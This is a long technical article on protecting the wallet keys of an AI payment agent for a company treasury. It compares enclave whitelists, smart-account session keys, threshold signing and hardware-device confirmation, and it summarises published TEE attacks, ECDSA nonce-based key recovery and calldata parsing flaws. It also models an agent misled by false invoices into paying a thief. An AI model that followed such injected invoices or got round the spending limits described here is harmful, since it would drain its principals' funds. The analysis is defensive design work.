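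Wallet companies have a more ordinary reason to give the owner an override. Torculas, writing for Crossmint, which sells agent wallets, argues in *The AI Agent Wallet Problem* that both the agent and its owner need control of the wallet, while the platform hosting the agent should have none. If only the agent can use the key in the TEE, the owner has no control unless the developer adds a "backdoor". Crossmint therefore uses a smart account with two keys. The agent's key stays in the TEE and works only within limits set by the contract. The owner can use the other key to halt the agent, change its permissions or withdraw the money.

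The objection to this override is that a thief who steals the owner's key doesn't need to attack the enclave or manipulate the agent. With Torculas's "master override", he can withdraw everything. If a company keeps the agent's key in a TEE but the owner's key in a browser extension, the more powerful key has the weaker protection.

Most of this objection is about giving one key the power to stop the agent, change the policy and make emergency withdrawals. Any administrator could have the power to stop the agent, because stopping it is urgent and misuse does little harm. Changing the policy should require two people and a delay. Emergency withdrawals could go only to a reserve account that the company chose in advance, so a thief with the recovery credential could move the money but not keep it. Ripple similarly advises giving its emergency policies a narrow scope, a high quorum and independent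 approvers. At Turnkey, these limits could apply to a separate recovery user but not to the root quorum, so the credentials of the quorum's members would still need the strongest protection.

An override also can't undo a payment. Marino and Juels mention Lobstar Wilde, an agent that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Its owner could have stopped later transfers, but preventing this one would have required a limit that was already in force.

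## What is lost if the enclave itself is broken?

Approvals, delays and deny policies work only while the enclave keeps the key secret and runs the program that attestation identified. An attacker might read the signing key, read a key that signs attestation reports, or make the policy check give the wrong answer. The treasury company would lose something different in each case.

### What each kind of break would cost the treasury

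Suppose the account holds 600,000 USDC, and the policy allows payments of up to 5,000 USDC each and 20,000 USDC a day, to listed suppliers only.

A thief who reads the signing key can send himself the whole 600,000 USDC in one transaction. The whitelist no longer restricts him, because the blockchain checks only the signature. Switching off the signer doesn't stop him either, because he no longer needs the agent or the enclave. If he reads the seed, he controls every account derived from it. In Turnkey's design, one quorum key protects many customers' seeds, so someone who read that key and had a copy of the database could presumably empty all their wallets.

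A thief with an attestation key can run his own program on an unprotected computer and produce a valid report that it is the real signer. The key doesn't open any account by itself, so the loss comes when somebody trusts that program with a secret. If the treasury ran its own signer in an Intel or AMD virtual machine, the service that releases the seed after checking attestation would send it to the thief. The company might also ask the false enclave to generate a new key, which the thief would know from the start. He could then wait until the account was full before stealing from it.

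If an attacker alters the program's execution or exploits a bug, the key may stay secret, but he gets signatures that the policy forbids. For example, the recipient check might accept a 40,000 USDC transfer to him. The company can stop further signatures by switching off the signer, but those he already has remain valid, and one of them might be an unlimited approval. This is the mildest of the three breaks, but it can become the worst, because an attacker who controls code inside the signer can usually read the key too.

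### Attacks through the memory modules

Server processors from Intel (with SGX and TDX) and AMD (with SEV-SNP) encrypt protected memory, so someone who taps the wires to a memory module (DDR5 in current servers) should see only scrambled data. Three attacks in 2025 got past this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the module and its slot. A fourth followed in September 2026.

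| Attack | Memory | Systems affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | About $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | The memory of a TDX virtual machine, and forged attestation |

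Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects the processor's memory accesses. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affects all systems with DDR4 memory, and KU Leuven says the attacker needs only limited access to the server's motherboard. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, doesn't redirect memory accesses but only observes them. According to SecurityWeek, it yielded a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both attacks as specific to third-generation Xeon processors.

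Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) soon removed that limit in *TEE.fail*, extending WireTap's approach to DDR5, fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping memory at about $170,000, but they used second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack and points out that the attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel.

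*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An eavesdropper who can't read the data can still recognise when it repeats. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write but could protect only 512 MB. The server version protects up to 1 TB but no longer varies the encryption in this way.

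Recognising repeats is enough to steal a signing key. Ethereum uses a signature scheme called ECDSA, as does Intel's attestation, and each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number *k*. If *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature, *z* is the hash of the message and *n* is a constant of the scheme, anyone who learns *k* can compute the private key *d*:

```
d = (s × k − z) ÷ r    (mod n)
```

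Everything on the right except *k* is normally public. Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's attestation key by watching the processor compute a single signature. On the AMD machine, they took ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a protected virtual machine. A wallet signer in such a virtual machine would do the same kind of computation, so this result is much closer to stealing a wallet key than the attestation results are, though an attacker would have to adapt the method to the signer's software.

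### Blockchain systems that relied on this hardware

Many blockchain networks let anyone whose machine passes attestation become an operator, and operators have full physical access to their own machines. The WireTap researchers forged attestation on Phala and Secret, two networks for confidential contracts, and got keys that decrypted contract data. The Hacker News (2025) also lists the storage network Crust and the project IntegriTEE as vulnerable.

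TEE.fail affected BuilderNet, a TDX system that assembles Ethereum blocks and processes millions of dollars each month. A dishonest operator could read its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. TEE.fail also broke the guarantees of every application built on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running ordinary programs in TDX, and that would include an agent's signer built with it.

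Secret Network's validators, the machines that run the network, all hold the same master key in their enclaves. In 2022 SGX.Fail showed that the key could be extracted through a processor flaw, without an interposer. Chuang and colleagues later used their interposer to extract the key directly from one node, without a stolen attestation key. Patching the 2022 flaw hadn't changed the design, in which breaking any one validator's enclave exposes everyone's data. A wallet company that copies one quorum key to many enclaves takes a similar risk, although it chooses where its machines are.

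### What Intel and AMD say

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the 2025 interposer attacks. Intel considers them outside the scope of its memory encryption, a limit it says it stated in 2021, and won't issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability. AMD likewise says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that microcode updates, its usual way of patching processors, can't change the encryption engine.

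Many customers buy enclave systems for protection from whoever runs the machine, but that operator can usually open it. Intel advises customers to understand how well the machine is physically protected. Owners can show which machines are theirs by identifying the certificates they hold. Intel also recommends a memory mode called cryptographic integrity, available on newer processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

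De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, discarded writes to memory so that the processor kept reading old data that still decrypted correctly. They switched a victim's TDX virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and then put the original data back, without changing the victim's attestation status. This worked only in TDX's default mode, but even with cryptographic integrity, they could give their own rogue virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. Intel's genuine firmware then signed the false report, so a verifier would find nothing wrong with the signature.

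The effect on AMD's system is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and both companies again placed the attack outside their threat models. The attacker needs brief physical access only once and can then work entirely through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician with access to the racks, or someone who tampers with the server before delivery, could do it.

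### Attacks that need no visit

The vendors can't dismiss software attacks in the same way, because protection from a hostile hypervisor is the purpose of SEV-SNP. Researchers disclosed at least five in 2026:

| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker controls | What he can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | The host | Alter execution inside a protected virtual machine |
| Fabricked | April | The host | Read and change its memory, forge attestation |
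| BadFuse | May | The host and its firmware | Extract a processor's root attestation secret |
| Mior | November | The hypervisor and BIOS | Read and change its memory, forge attestation |
| Skyfall | November | The hypervisor | Read its data |

StackWarp is the clearest example of altered execution. It moves the stack pointer, which tells a running program where to find its working data and where to continue after a function ends. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), attackers could use it to bypass a password prompt without reading the virtual machine's memory. A whitelist check is also a yes-or-no decision in software, so a hostile host could plausibly bypass it too. Researchers also recovered a private key for RSA, another signature scheme, from one faulty signature. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and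 had released microcode for most affected processors by October 2025.

Fabricked and Mior both interfere with the processor's internal memory routing while the machine starts. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked had a 100% success rate. XCA's *Mior* (2026), by the researchers who found the second attack, describes it as corrupting that routing "yet again". AMD's security processor treats the memory protections as set up when they aren't. A second attack on the same part of the design within a year suggests that patches are fixing individual faults, not the underlying problem.

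All five target AMD. This may say as much about where researchers looked as about which company's hardware is safer.

### How much of this applies to AWS Nitro?

These attacks targeted Intel's and AMD's systems, not Nitro. A stolen Intel or AMD attestation key can't produce a Nitro attestation document, because that document's chain of signatures starts from Amazon's root certificate. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and BIOS, which a Nitro customer doesn't have. The host in Turnkey's design is a virtual machine on Amazon's hardware, so an attacker who takes it over still lacks the access these attacks require.

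Amazon already has physical access to the servers. Turnkey claims that even the cloud provider can't read its enclaves' memory, but it makes a weaker claim in its technical paper: "We trust AWS attestations because we trust Amazon as infrastructure operators." A customer has to trust that Amazon's technicians don't install interposers, that its hypervisor has no serious holes and that nobody steals its attestation keys. There's no obvious reason why a Nitro server's memory would be harder to tap than another server's, so the protection against tapping is Amazon's control over who enters the building.

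A hypervisor bug is probably the more realistic danger for most customers. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November 2026, researchers read 127 GB of memory from a DigitalOcean server through a customer's virtual machine on it. The flaw affected AMD machines that let customers run other virtual machines inside their own. A similar flaw in Nitro could let another Amazon customer read the treasury's signing key, though this incident isn't evidence that Nitro has one.

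The lack of published breaks is weaker evidence of security for Nitro than it would be for AMD. Anyone can buy an AMD server and attack it on a workbench, but Amazon doesn't sell its Nitro servers, so independent researchers can't test them in the same way.

Users of TDX and SEV-SNP also increasingly depend on the data center's owner. Chuang and colleagues report that, after their disclosure, deployments began to verify that a processor is in a secure cloud, or to accept only particular processors. A customer who does this trusts the cloud company to keep attackers away from the machine, much as a Nitro customer does. Unlike Nitro, TDX and SEV-SNP are still meant to keep out the cloud company's software and remote administrators.

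For the treasury company, Nitro is probably safer than a machine whose operator it doesn't know. Few Amazon employees would risk prison for a share of 600,000 USDC. A wallet company's quorum key might protect billions, which would give a thief much more reason to bribe a technician. In 2025 Turnkey planned to expand to other cloud providers and to customers' own machines. If it used the same quorum key everywhere, a thief could take the key from whichever platform was weakest.

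### Bugs in the signer's own code

A signer can also fail even if its hardware is secure, for example if its parser and the blockchain read the same bytes differently. Suppose a manipulated agent requests a `transfer` to an attacker who has taken over a supplier's account, and leaves off the last byte of the calldata. The amount now has 31 bytes instead of 32. A parser that doesn't check the length might read them as 250,000,000, or 250 USDC. Ethereum fills in the missing byte with zero, which multiplies the amount by 256, so a contract that accepted the call would pay 64,000 USDC. Contracts from current Solidity compilers reject calldata that is too short, but some older ones accept it.

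A good defence is for the signer to re-encode the fields it has decoded and refuse to sign unless the result matches the original bytes. Here the result would be 68 bytes instead of 67. Developers can also run large numbers of unusual transactions through both the parser and real Ethereum software, and investigate every difference in their results.

Weak randomness can expose the key without any break-in. If the random seed is predictable, an attacker can generate likely seeds and see whether the resulting addresses hold money. A repeated *k* is just as bad. If the signer uses the same *k* for two different messages, anyone can compute it from the signatures on the blockchain:

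```
k = (z1 − z2) ÷ (s1 − s2)    (mod n)
```

The earlier formula then gives the private key. Most modern signing software avoids this by calculating *k* from the private key and the message, so different messages get different values. This creates a smaller risk, because if the signer handles the same message twice and a hardware fault corrupts one of the calculations, the two results can reveal the key. The signer should therefore verify each signature before releasing it.

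An attacker can also put a back door into software that the signer's developers use. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a campaign that began on November 10, in which someone used stolen credentials to add malware to tens of thousands of GitHub repositories. The malware ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent secrets, including cloud credentials, to the attacker.

An enclave without a network connection makes it harder for malware to send out a key, but a malicious signing library wouldn't need a connection. It could choose values of *k* that its author can predict. Every signature would verify normally, and the author could compute the key from public transactions. A reproducible build wouldn't reveal the back door, so somebody has to read the library's code. That is a good reason to use few libraries in the enclave.

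Turnkey splits its system across several enclaves, which keeps wallet keys away from a back door in the parser, but not from one in the signing library. Trail of Bits' *Beyond bug hunting* says the consultancy helped Turnkey standardise its key hierarchy, which determines how much an attacker can access with one stolen key.

Frontier models in 2026 will probably help both attackers and defenders find such bugs sooner. Help Net Security reports that AI agents have rebuilt source code from shipped programs, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) says AI tools can now produce a working exploit within hours of a bug's details being published.

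### Detecting a stolen key

Copying a key may leave no trace, as the DDRop experiment shows. The first sign is often a transaction that the company can't explain. To catch such transactions early, a program outside the signer should continuously check the account's transactions against the signer's records. If a transaction has no record, the company should act as if somebody has copied the key, although a hostile host could have deleted the record instead.

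If the thief's first transaction takes all 600,000 USDC, the alarm comes too late for that account, but it can still help protect funds in other accounts that use the same seed or enclave. The company should also watch the address on chains it doesn't use, since the key works there too.

A forbidden transaction in the signer's records points to a bug, altered execution or a bad policy. The company should then switch off the signer before investigating. It should also replace the key, which may no longer be secret.

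### Moving the money

The company needs a new key from a new seed, in a signer without the same flaw. The seed must be new even if the thief has only one account's key, because under the usual Ethereum path, someone with that key and the parent's extended public key can compute the keys of neighbouring accounts. Companies sometimes don't treat the extended public key as secret and give it to accounting software that lists their addresses.

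Generating a new key during an emergency wastes time, and the whitelist would normally block a transfer of the whole balance. A reserve account for emergency withdrawals, set up and tested in advance, solves both problems. Its key should be in a different kind of signer, such as a hardware wallet in a safe, because otherwise an attack that compromised the treasury's key might also compromise the reserve's.

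The company and the thief then hold the same key, and the network treats their transactions equally. If the company's transfer is publicly visible before it is confirmed, the thief can see it and offer a higher fee for his own. The company can give him less warning by sending the transfer privately to a block builder that accepts such transactions. The account also needs ether for the fee, and the thief can take any that the company sends there. Asking Circle to freeze the address may also help.

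Customers may keep paying the old address for months, so the company has to give them the new one and remove the old one from its invoices. It should also replace the old address in any contract that gives that address authority, because the thief can still use that authority after the balance is gone.

### Raising the minimum firmware version

Before putting a new key in a TDX or SEV-SNP machine, the company should require firmware that fixes the flaw. AMD designed its attestation keys so that a verifier can enforce this. Each processor has a root secret, which it hashes repeatedly to get the key for a particular firmware version, with fewer hashes for newer versions. A thief who has the key for version 20 can hash it to get the key for version 19, but he can't reverse the hash to get the key for version 21. A verifier that requires version 21 will reject his reports.

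Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't help if an attacker has the processor's root secret, because he can then forge a report for any version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this secret from an EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. They loaded old firmware with a known flaw, then exploited missing write protection on the processor's fuses, which store permanent settings and secrets. A verifier would have to reject Milan processors entirely, or accept only specific chips it knows are in a safe place. The same applies to TEE.fail, which extracted Intel's keys from machines whose status was fully up to date.

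Updates also arrive slowly. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD's list of fixes includes firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated August 12, 2026. But AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. If the treasury raised its minimum before its cloud provider installed the update, its signer would fail the check and couldn't get its seed after a restart. The treasury might have to choose between running with a known vulnerability and paying suppliers by hand for a few weeks.

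None of these updates makes a leaked signing key safe again. A smart account can replace its key, but an ordinary account's address comes from the key, so a new key means a new address. Even if the thief returns the money, nobody can prove that he kept no copy of the key.

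## What do on-chain rules, split keys and human confirmation add?

Anyone who steals an ordinary account's key can control the account, because the network accepts anything signed with that key. Other designs reduce the reliance on one key in one enclave. A contract can enforce the limits on the blockchain itself, several machines can each hold part of the key, or a person can confirm transactions on a separate device.

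### Smart accounts

A smart account is a contract that holds the money and sets its own rules for whose requests to carry out. An ordinary account relies instead on Ethereum's built-in signature check (OpenZeppelin, *Account Abstraction*). If the treasury company used a smart account, the agent's key would be one of several authorised signers. Before acting on a request from that key, the contract would check the call's target, selector and arguments against the key's limits.

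If a thief copies the agent's key, the contract applies the same limits to him. Under the limits in the previous section, he could send at most 20,000 USDC a day, and only to listed suppliers, instead of taking all 600,000. The owners can then replace the key.

On-chain limits also prevent a hostile host from rolling back the spending total, because the contract keeps that total on the blockchain. If fifty requests arrive at once, the network runs them one after another, so each one is added to the total before the next one runs.

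### One payment with a session key

A session key is an authorised key with narrow permissions and usually a short life. ZeroDev's *Permissions (Session Keys)* describes how they work in Kernel, a smart account. Each permission combines one signer, any number of policies and one "action", which is the function that the account uses to run calls. The treasury's agent could have these policies:

| Policy | Setting |
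|---|---|
| Call | USDC `transfer` to listed suppliers, up to 5,000 USDC, with no ether attached; similar entries for `approve` and the swap |
| Gas | A cap on network fees |
| Rate limit | A maximum number of operations per day |
| Timestamp | Valid for 30 days |
| Signature | No messages |

An owner registers the key's public half with the account. The agent can then pay a supplier under Ethereum's *ERC-4337*, a standard that lets smart accounts start transactions without any change to the network:

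1. The agent builds a UserOperation, which resembles a transaction. It names the treasury's account and contains calldata telling that account to call USDC's `transfer`.
2. The session key signs a hash of the operation. The hash also covers the chain and the address of the EntryPoint, a shared contract that processes these operations, so nobody can reuse the signature elsewhere.
3. A program called a bundler simulates the checks and puts the operation into an ordinary transaction, usually with other customers' operations.
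4. The EntryPoint calls the account's `validateUserOp` function, which checks the signature and the session key's policies.
5. If the checks pass, the EntryPoint calls the account again with the calldata, and the account calls USDC.

If a thief with the session key puts his own address in step 1, the operation fails at step 4. According to Zealynx's *Session Key*, an operation that exceeds any constraint fails validation, and the account never runs it. The bundler normally catches this in simulation, so the treasury pays no fee.

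The owner may need to revoke the key while the agent has operations waiting. ERC-4337 lets an account keep many independent sequences of serial numbers, so the owner's operation doesn't have to wait for the agent's.

The policies need as much care as an enclave's whitelist. ZeroDev's rate limit counts operations, but one operation can contain several calls. If the account accepts batches, a limit of four operations a day can allow more than four payments of 5,000 USDC. ZeroDev also offers a "sudo" policy that permits anything, which a developer might use in testing and forget to replace.

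On-chain whitelists also have the same gaps as selector rules. In ZeroDev's call policy, the developer gives a function name and a condition for each argument. But one deployed version, whose source code is on the blockchain explorer Etherscan, stores each condition with an offset into the calldata. This works for `transfer`, but the policy could check the wrong data if an argument is a list.

A newer draft Ethereum standard for agent wallets would be too weak for the treasury. Its policy lists permitted contracts and named actions such as "transfer", and caps the value per transaction in ether's smallest unit. It has no field for a token's recipient or amount, so a wallet that checked only the listed fields would let the agent send all the company's USDC to any address.

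MetaMask has a stricter option that fixes the entire calldata. Its sample permission allows only one call, which sets a particular spender's USDC allowance to zero. That would suit an automatic emergency program, because anyone who stole its key could only revoke that allowance.

### One payment through Zodiac Roles

Zodiac Roles, from the developer Gnosis Guild, adds a similar permission layer to an existing smart account, such as one made by Safe. Gnosis Guild describes three addresses in its configuration. The "avatar" is the account with the money, the "target" is the contract that receives approved calls (usually the same account), and the "owner" can change the roles. The treasury company would use it like this:

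1. The Safe's owners authorise the Roles contract to act for the Safe, and make a group of administrators the owner of the Roles contract.
2. The administrators create a role for paying invoices and assign the agent's address to it. The agent doesn't become an owner of the Safe.
3. They permit `transfer` on the USDC contract, with conditions on the recipient and amount. Zodiac Wiki's *Zodiac Roles Modifier* shows that they can also choose an execution type for each function, so they would permit an ordinary call and not a `delegatecall`.
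4. To pay a supplier, the agent sends the Roles contract an ordinary transaction containing the proposed call. The contract checks that the sender has the role and that the call meets its conditions, then has the Safe make the payment.

Gnosis Guild also supports limits on how often a member can use a permission, and thresholds on the permission's arguments. A daily allowance for the total amount would suit the treasury better than a limit on the number of operations, because it could then pay either twenty small invoices or four large ones.

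The agent's address needs some ether for fees. A thief with its key can take that ether, but can't take more of the Safe's money than the role allows. The role doesn't restrict the Safe's owners, who can still sign any transaction, as Bybit's employees did.

### The costs of on-chain rules

Every check on the blockchain costs gas. Under ERC-4337, bundlers require each operation to pay for its data plus an overhead of 50,000 gas before the account runs any checks. That overhead is more than twice the cost of a plain ether payment. Another contract can pay the fee on the company's behalf.

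The agent can also waste gas. If an operation leaves at least 40,000 of the gas reserved for its main call unused, the EntryPoint charges 10% of the unused amount. An operation that reserves 1,000,000 gas and uses 60,000 therefore costs an extra 94,000 gas.

On-chain rules are public, and Zodiac Wiki describes a query tool for exploring the permissions of any Roles contract. The treasury's past payments already reveal its suppliers' addresses, but the rules could also reveal suppliers it hasn't paid yet and the exact payment caps. An attacker could use this information to choose which supplier's account to take over and how large a false invoice to send.

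A contract also has less information than an off-chain policy. It can't check a purchase order or the company's email unless somebody puts evidence of them on the blockchain. An early version of *EIP-4337* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) also barred checks made before execution from reading other contracts' changeable data. Otherwise an operation could pass the bundler's simulation, then fail when the data changed, leaving the bundler to pay for the wasted computation. Ethereum's *ERC-7562* applies its restrictions only to validation, so the account can check a market price during execution. But if it rejects the swap at that stage, the treasury still pays the fee.

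A contract can also do things during execution that an enclave can't. It can cancel a swap that returns too little, as Ghosh's wallet contract does, and it can check the exchange's code when the call is made. The code check works only if the exchange exposes the address of its current implementation, because a contract can't directly read another contract's storage. ERC-4337 operations can also have an expiry time, which limits how long a hostile host can delay one.

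A bug in the account's own code can expose money that a leaked session key couldn't reach. ERC-4337 keeps individual accounts simpler by moving shared work into the EntryPoint contract, but according to the standard, this concentrates the security risk there. Most of these accounts are expected to be upgradeable. Whoever controls upgrades can remove the limits, and a careless upgrade can overwrite the account's records.

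A missing rule can be as dangerous as a broken one. Callcium's *Enforcement* documents a library that contracts can use to check calldata. In one of its sample patterns, a function with no policy attached runs without any check. Another pattern blocks the call in that case, which is much safer. Callcium labels the library pre-release and unaudited.

Finally, a smart account works only on chains that can run its code, which excludes Bitcoin, and the company has to deploy and configure it on each chain. Older Ethereum smart accounts may need a wrapper because they have no `validateUserOp` function. An ordinary account can gain smart-account features through an EIP-7702 authorisation, but its original private key can still sign ordinary transactions that ignore the contract's limits, so the treasury would be better off moving its money to a new contract account.

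### Signing with parts of a key

Threshold signing splits a private key into shares kept on different machines, which produce a signature together without ever reconstructing the key. Algithami describes it as part of a move towards stronger custody, because a thief can't get the key from any one machine.

The basic idea needs only a straight line. To let any two of three machines sign, the shares of a private key *d* could be:

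```
share 1 = d + a
share 2 = d + 2a        (all mod n)
share 3 = d + 3a
```

Here *a* is a random secret number and *n* is the constant from the signature scheme. One share gives no information about *d*, because every possible *d* is consistent with that share for some value of *a*. Two shares determine the line, and therefore the key. For example, *d* equals twice share 1 minus share 2.

The machines must not do that calculation on any one computer, or the computer would learn the key. Instead, each uses its own share in a joint calculation of the signature. For ECDSA, the second part of the signature is:

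```
s = (z + r × d) ÷ k    (mod n)
```

The machines have to compute this without any of them learning *d* or *k*, which generally requires them to exchange several messages. They can also generate the shares together at the start, so that the complete key never exists.

For the treasury, the agent's server could hold one share, a wallet company's policy service another, and the owner a third in a safe. The agent's server sends each proposed transaction to the policy service, which checks it against the whitelist and contributes its share only if the policy permits the transaction. The service has to compute the transaction's hash itself, for the same reason an enclave does.

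The blockchain receives one ordinary signature, so this arrangement works on chains without smart accounts, keeps the whitelist private and adds no network fee. But the signature doesn't show which shares produced it. A payment signed with the owner's and agent's shares, without the policy service, would look the same as one the service had helped sign. If a company kept both of those shares on the finance director's laptop, anyone who took over the laptop could bypass the policy.

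*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* proposes that an agent on untrusted servers run as copies on several machines, each holding a share of the key. The machines would agree on a transaction before signing it together. The key stays safe as long as a majority of the machines are secure. This protects against a compromised server, but not much against prompt injection, because a false invoice could mislead every copy in the same way. The copies may also have trouble agreeing on legitimate payments, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

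### The dispute over TEEs

Companies that sell threshold signing say it removes the single point of failure in a TEE. MPost's *Cobo Introduces AI-Focused Agentic Wallet To Enable Secure Autonomous Blockchain Transactions* reports this argument from Cobo, a custody company. Cobo says that TEEs, API credentials and ordinary accounts rely heavily on software protections and can expose assets if a system is compromised or a language model is manipulated. Its own wallet requires several parties to take part in each signature, which Cobo presents as a mathematically enforced protection.

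The case for splitting the key is strong when the threat is theft. An attacker who breaks into the treasury's enclave can take the whole key. If the key is split across three machines, breaking into one of them yields only a share that is useless by itself. The machines can also replace their shares from time to time without changing the account's address, so a thief with an old share has to start again, as long as the machines have deleted the other old shares.

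The case for split keys is much weaker when the language model has been manipulated. A manipulated agent will contribute its share to a theft, so only the policy service can stop it. An attacker who also controls that service has the two shares needed to sign. The cryptography prevents either party from signing alone, but it doesn't ensure that the policy service follows the policy.

This is also why counting the shares can be misleading. Three machines run by the same company, with the same software and administrators, may all fall to one attack. Enough dishonest shareholders can also collude to sign anything, and a wallet company that holds the policy share and hosts the agent can do this alone. The treasury should therefore ensure that no other organisation controls enough shares to sign.

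The policy service can run in an enclave, which lets customers check its code by attestation. An attacker who broke that enclave would get only one share of the key. A commenter on the *Key Management* proposal argues that TEEs protect the integrity of a computation better than they protect secrets. If that's right, an enclave is better suited to checking a policy than to storing an entire key. But attacks such as StackWarp can also alter a program's execution, so TEEs don't guarantee integrity either.

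Cobo adds task-specific limits called Pacts, which specify what the agent may do and expire when the task is finished. A Pact could be much tighter than a permanent whitelist, since an agent paying one invoice needs only one recipient and one amount. However, Pacts are generated dynamically, and their value depends on who sets the limits. If the agent drafts a Pact after reading a false invoice, it may request permission to pay the thief. Cobo also has a mode in which the user must authorise each transaction.

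### A person with a device

Ledger's Agent Stack relies on this kind of authorisation for every sensitive action. Ledger (2026) says that a compromised agent can request a signature but can't get one without the user's approval. Ledger tested the toolkit with more than 1,000 agents in a private preview, but its announcement doesn't report how users handled malicious requests.

In the design for remote agents, the agent queues a proposed transaction and the user approves or rejects it later. The device displays the details in readable form, which Ledger calls Clear Signing, and an attacker who controls the agent's computer can't change that screen. This is an advantage over approval on a laptop, where malware might show the finance director one payment while he approves another.

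The first drawback of human confirmation is delay. One of Ledger's examples is an agent that drafts a swap when ether falls 10% in a day and waits for the user to approve it. If the user is asleep, the price may be very different by the time they respond. The swap could then fail because its minimum output is too high, or go through at a price the user no longer wants.

The second problem is fatigue. If the treasury receives sixty invoices a day and each takes a minute to check, the reviewer spends an hour a day checking them and may well stop reading carefully after a few weeks. Even a reviewer who catches 95% of bad requests has a 64% chance of missing at least one of twenty, if the mistakes are independent. An attacker who can keep sending invoices will therefore probably get one approved eventually.

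Ledger's *Don’t Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) proposes a sensible compromise in which fixed policies on secure hardware permit routine actions, and people approve only those that are high-risk or outside the policy, such as the treasury's 6,000 USDC invoice. Ledger says its product for institutions already works this way, with the policy in a hardware security module. This is quite close to an enclave whitelist with a human override. But when Ledger launched Agent Stack in July, its policies were not due until later in the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026). Ledger still describes its agent tools as in early development.

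A reviewer can also approve a transaction without understanding it. A clear screen helps with a simple payment, but most finance directors may not understand a batch of calls to an unfamiliar contract, even if every field is readable. If the device can decode only part of the call, the rest may appear as hexadecimal digits, as it did for Bybit's signers. Even a simple payment shows an address that the reviewer can't recognise from memory. The reviewer has to compare it with a record that the agent can't change, because if the invoice is fraudulent, checking against it would only confirm that the agent had copied the thief's address correctly.

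### What each design can still lose

The table below uses the account with 600,000 USDC. The policy caps the daily total, including swaps and approvals, at 20,000 USDC and allows payments only to listed suppliers. In the on-chain design, the agent's server holds a session key. The threshold design requires two of the three shares described above to sign, and its policy service runs on an ordinary server. In the combined design, the session key is in an enclave, and both the enclave and the smart account check each call. The table's entries apply if the limits are written correctly and any off-chain totals are accurate.

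| Failure | Enclave whitelist alone | On-chain whitelist | Threshold signing | Enclave plus on-chain rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated agent | 20,000 USDC a day in false payments or bad swaps | The same, even if the attacker copies the key | 20,000 USDC a day, unless the attacker also gets another share | 20,000 USDC a day |
| Malicious policy edit | The whole balance | The whole balance | The whole balance, with the agent's cooperation | 20,000 USDC a day if only the enclave's policy changes; the whole balance if the on-chain rules change |
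| Broken enclave | The whole balance | Nothing, because there is no enclave | Nothing, because there is no enclave | 20,000 USDC a day until the owners revoke the key |
| Dishonest provider | The whole balance if it can extract the key or change the code; otherwise delays and old policies | The whole balance if it controls upgrades; otherwise mainly delays | The whole balance if it gets a second share or the agent's cooperation; otherwise delays | 20,000 USDC a day if it controls only the enclave; the whole balance if it controls upgrades |
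| Exchange upgraded to steal | 20,000 USDC a day; less if the enclave checks the code | 20,000 USDC a day; possibly nothing if the account checks the code during the call | 20,000 USDC a day; less if the policy service checks the code | 20,000 USDC a day; possibly nothing with an on-chain check |

A malicious upgrade to USDC itself could take the whole balance under any of these designs, because the USDC contract records who owns what.

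Under the combined design, the owners can still change the smart account without going through the enclave, so a thief with enough of the owners' keys can withdraw everything.

An ERC-4337 operation reaches the enclave as a typed message with the payment encoded in a bytes field, so the enclave is a second defence only if it decodes the call inside that field. Otherwise only the smart account limits the agent, and a bug in that account could cost the treasury its whole balance.
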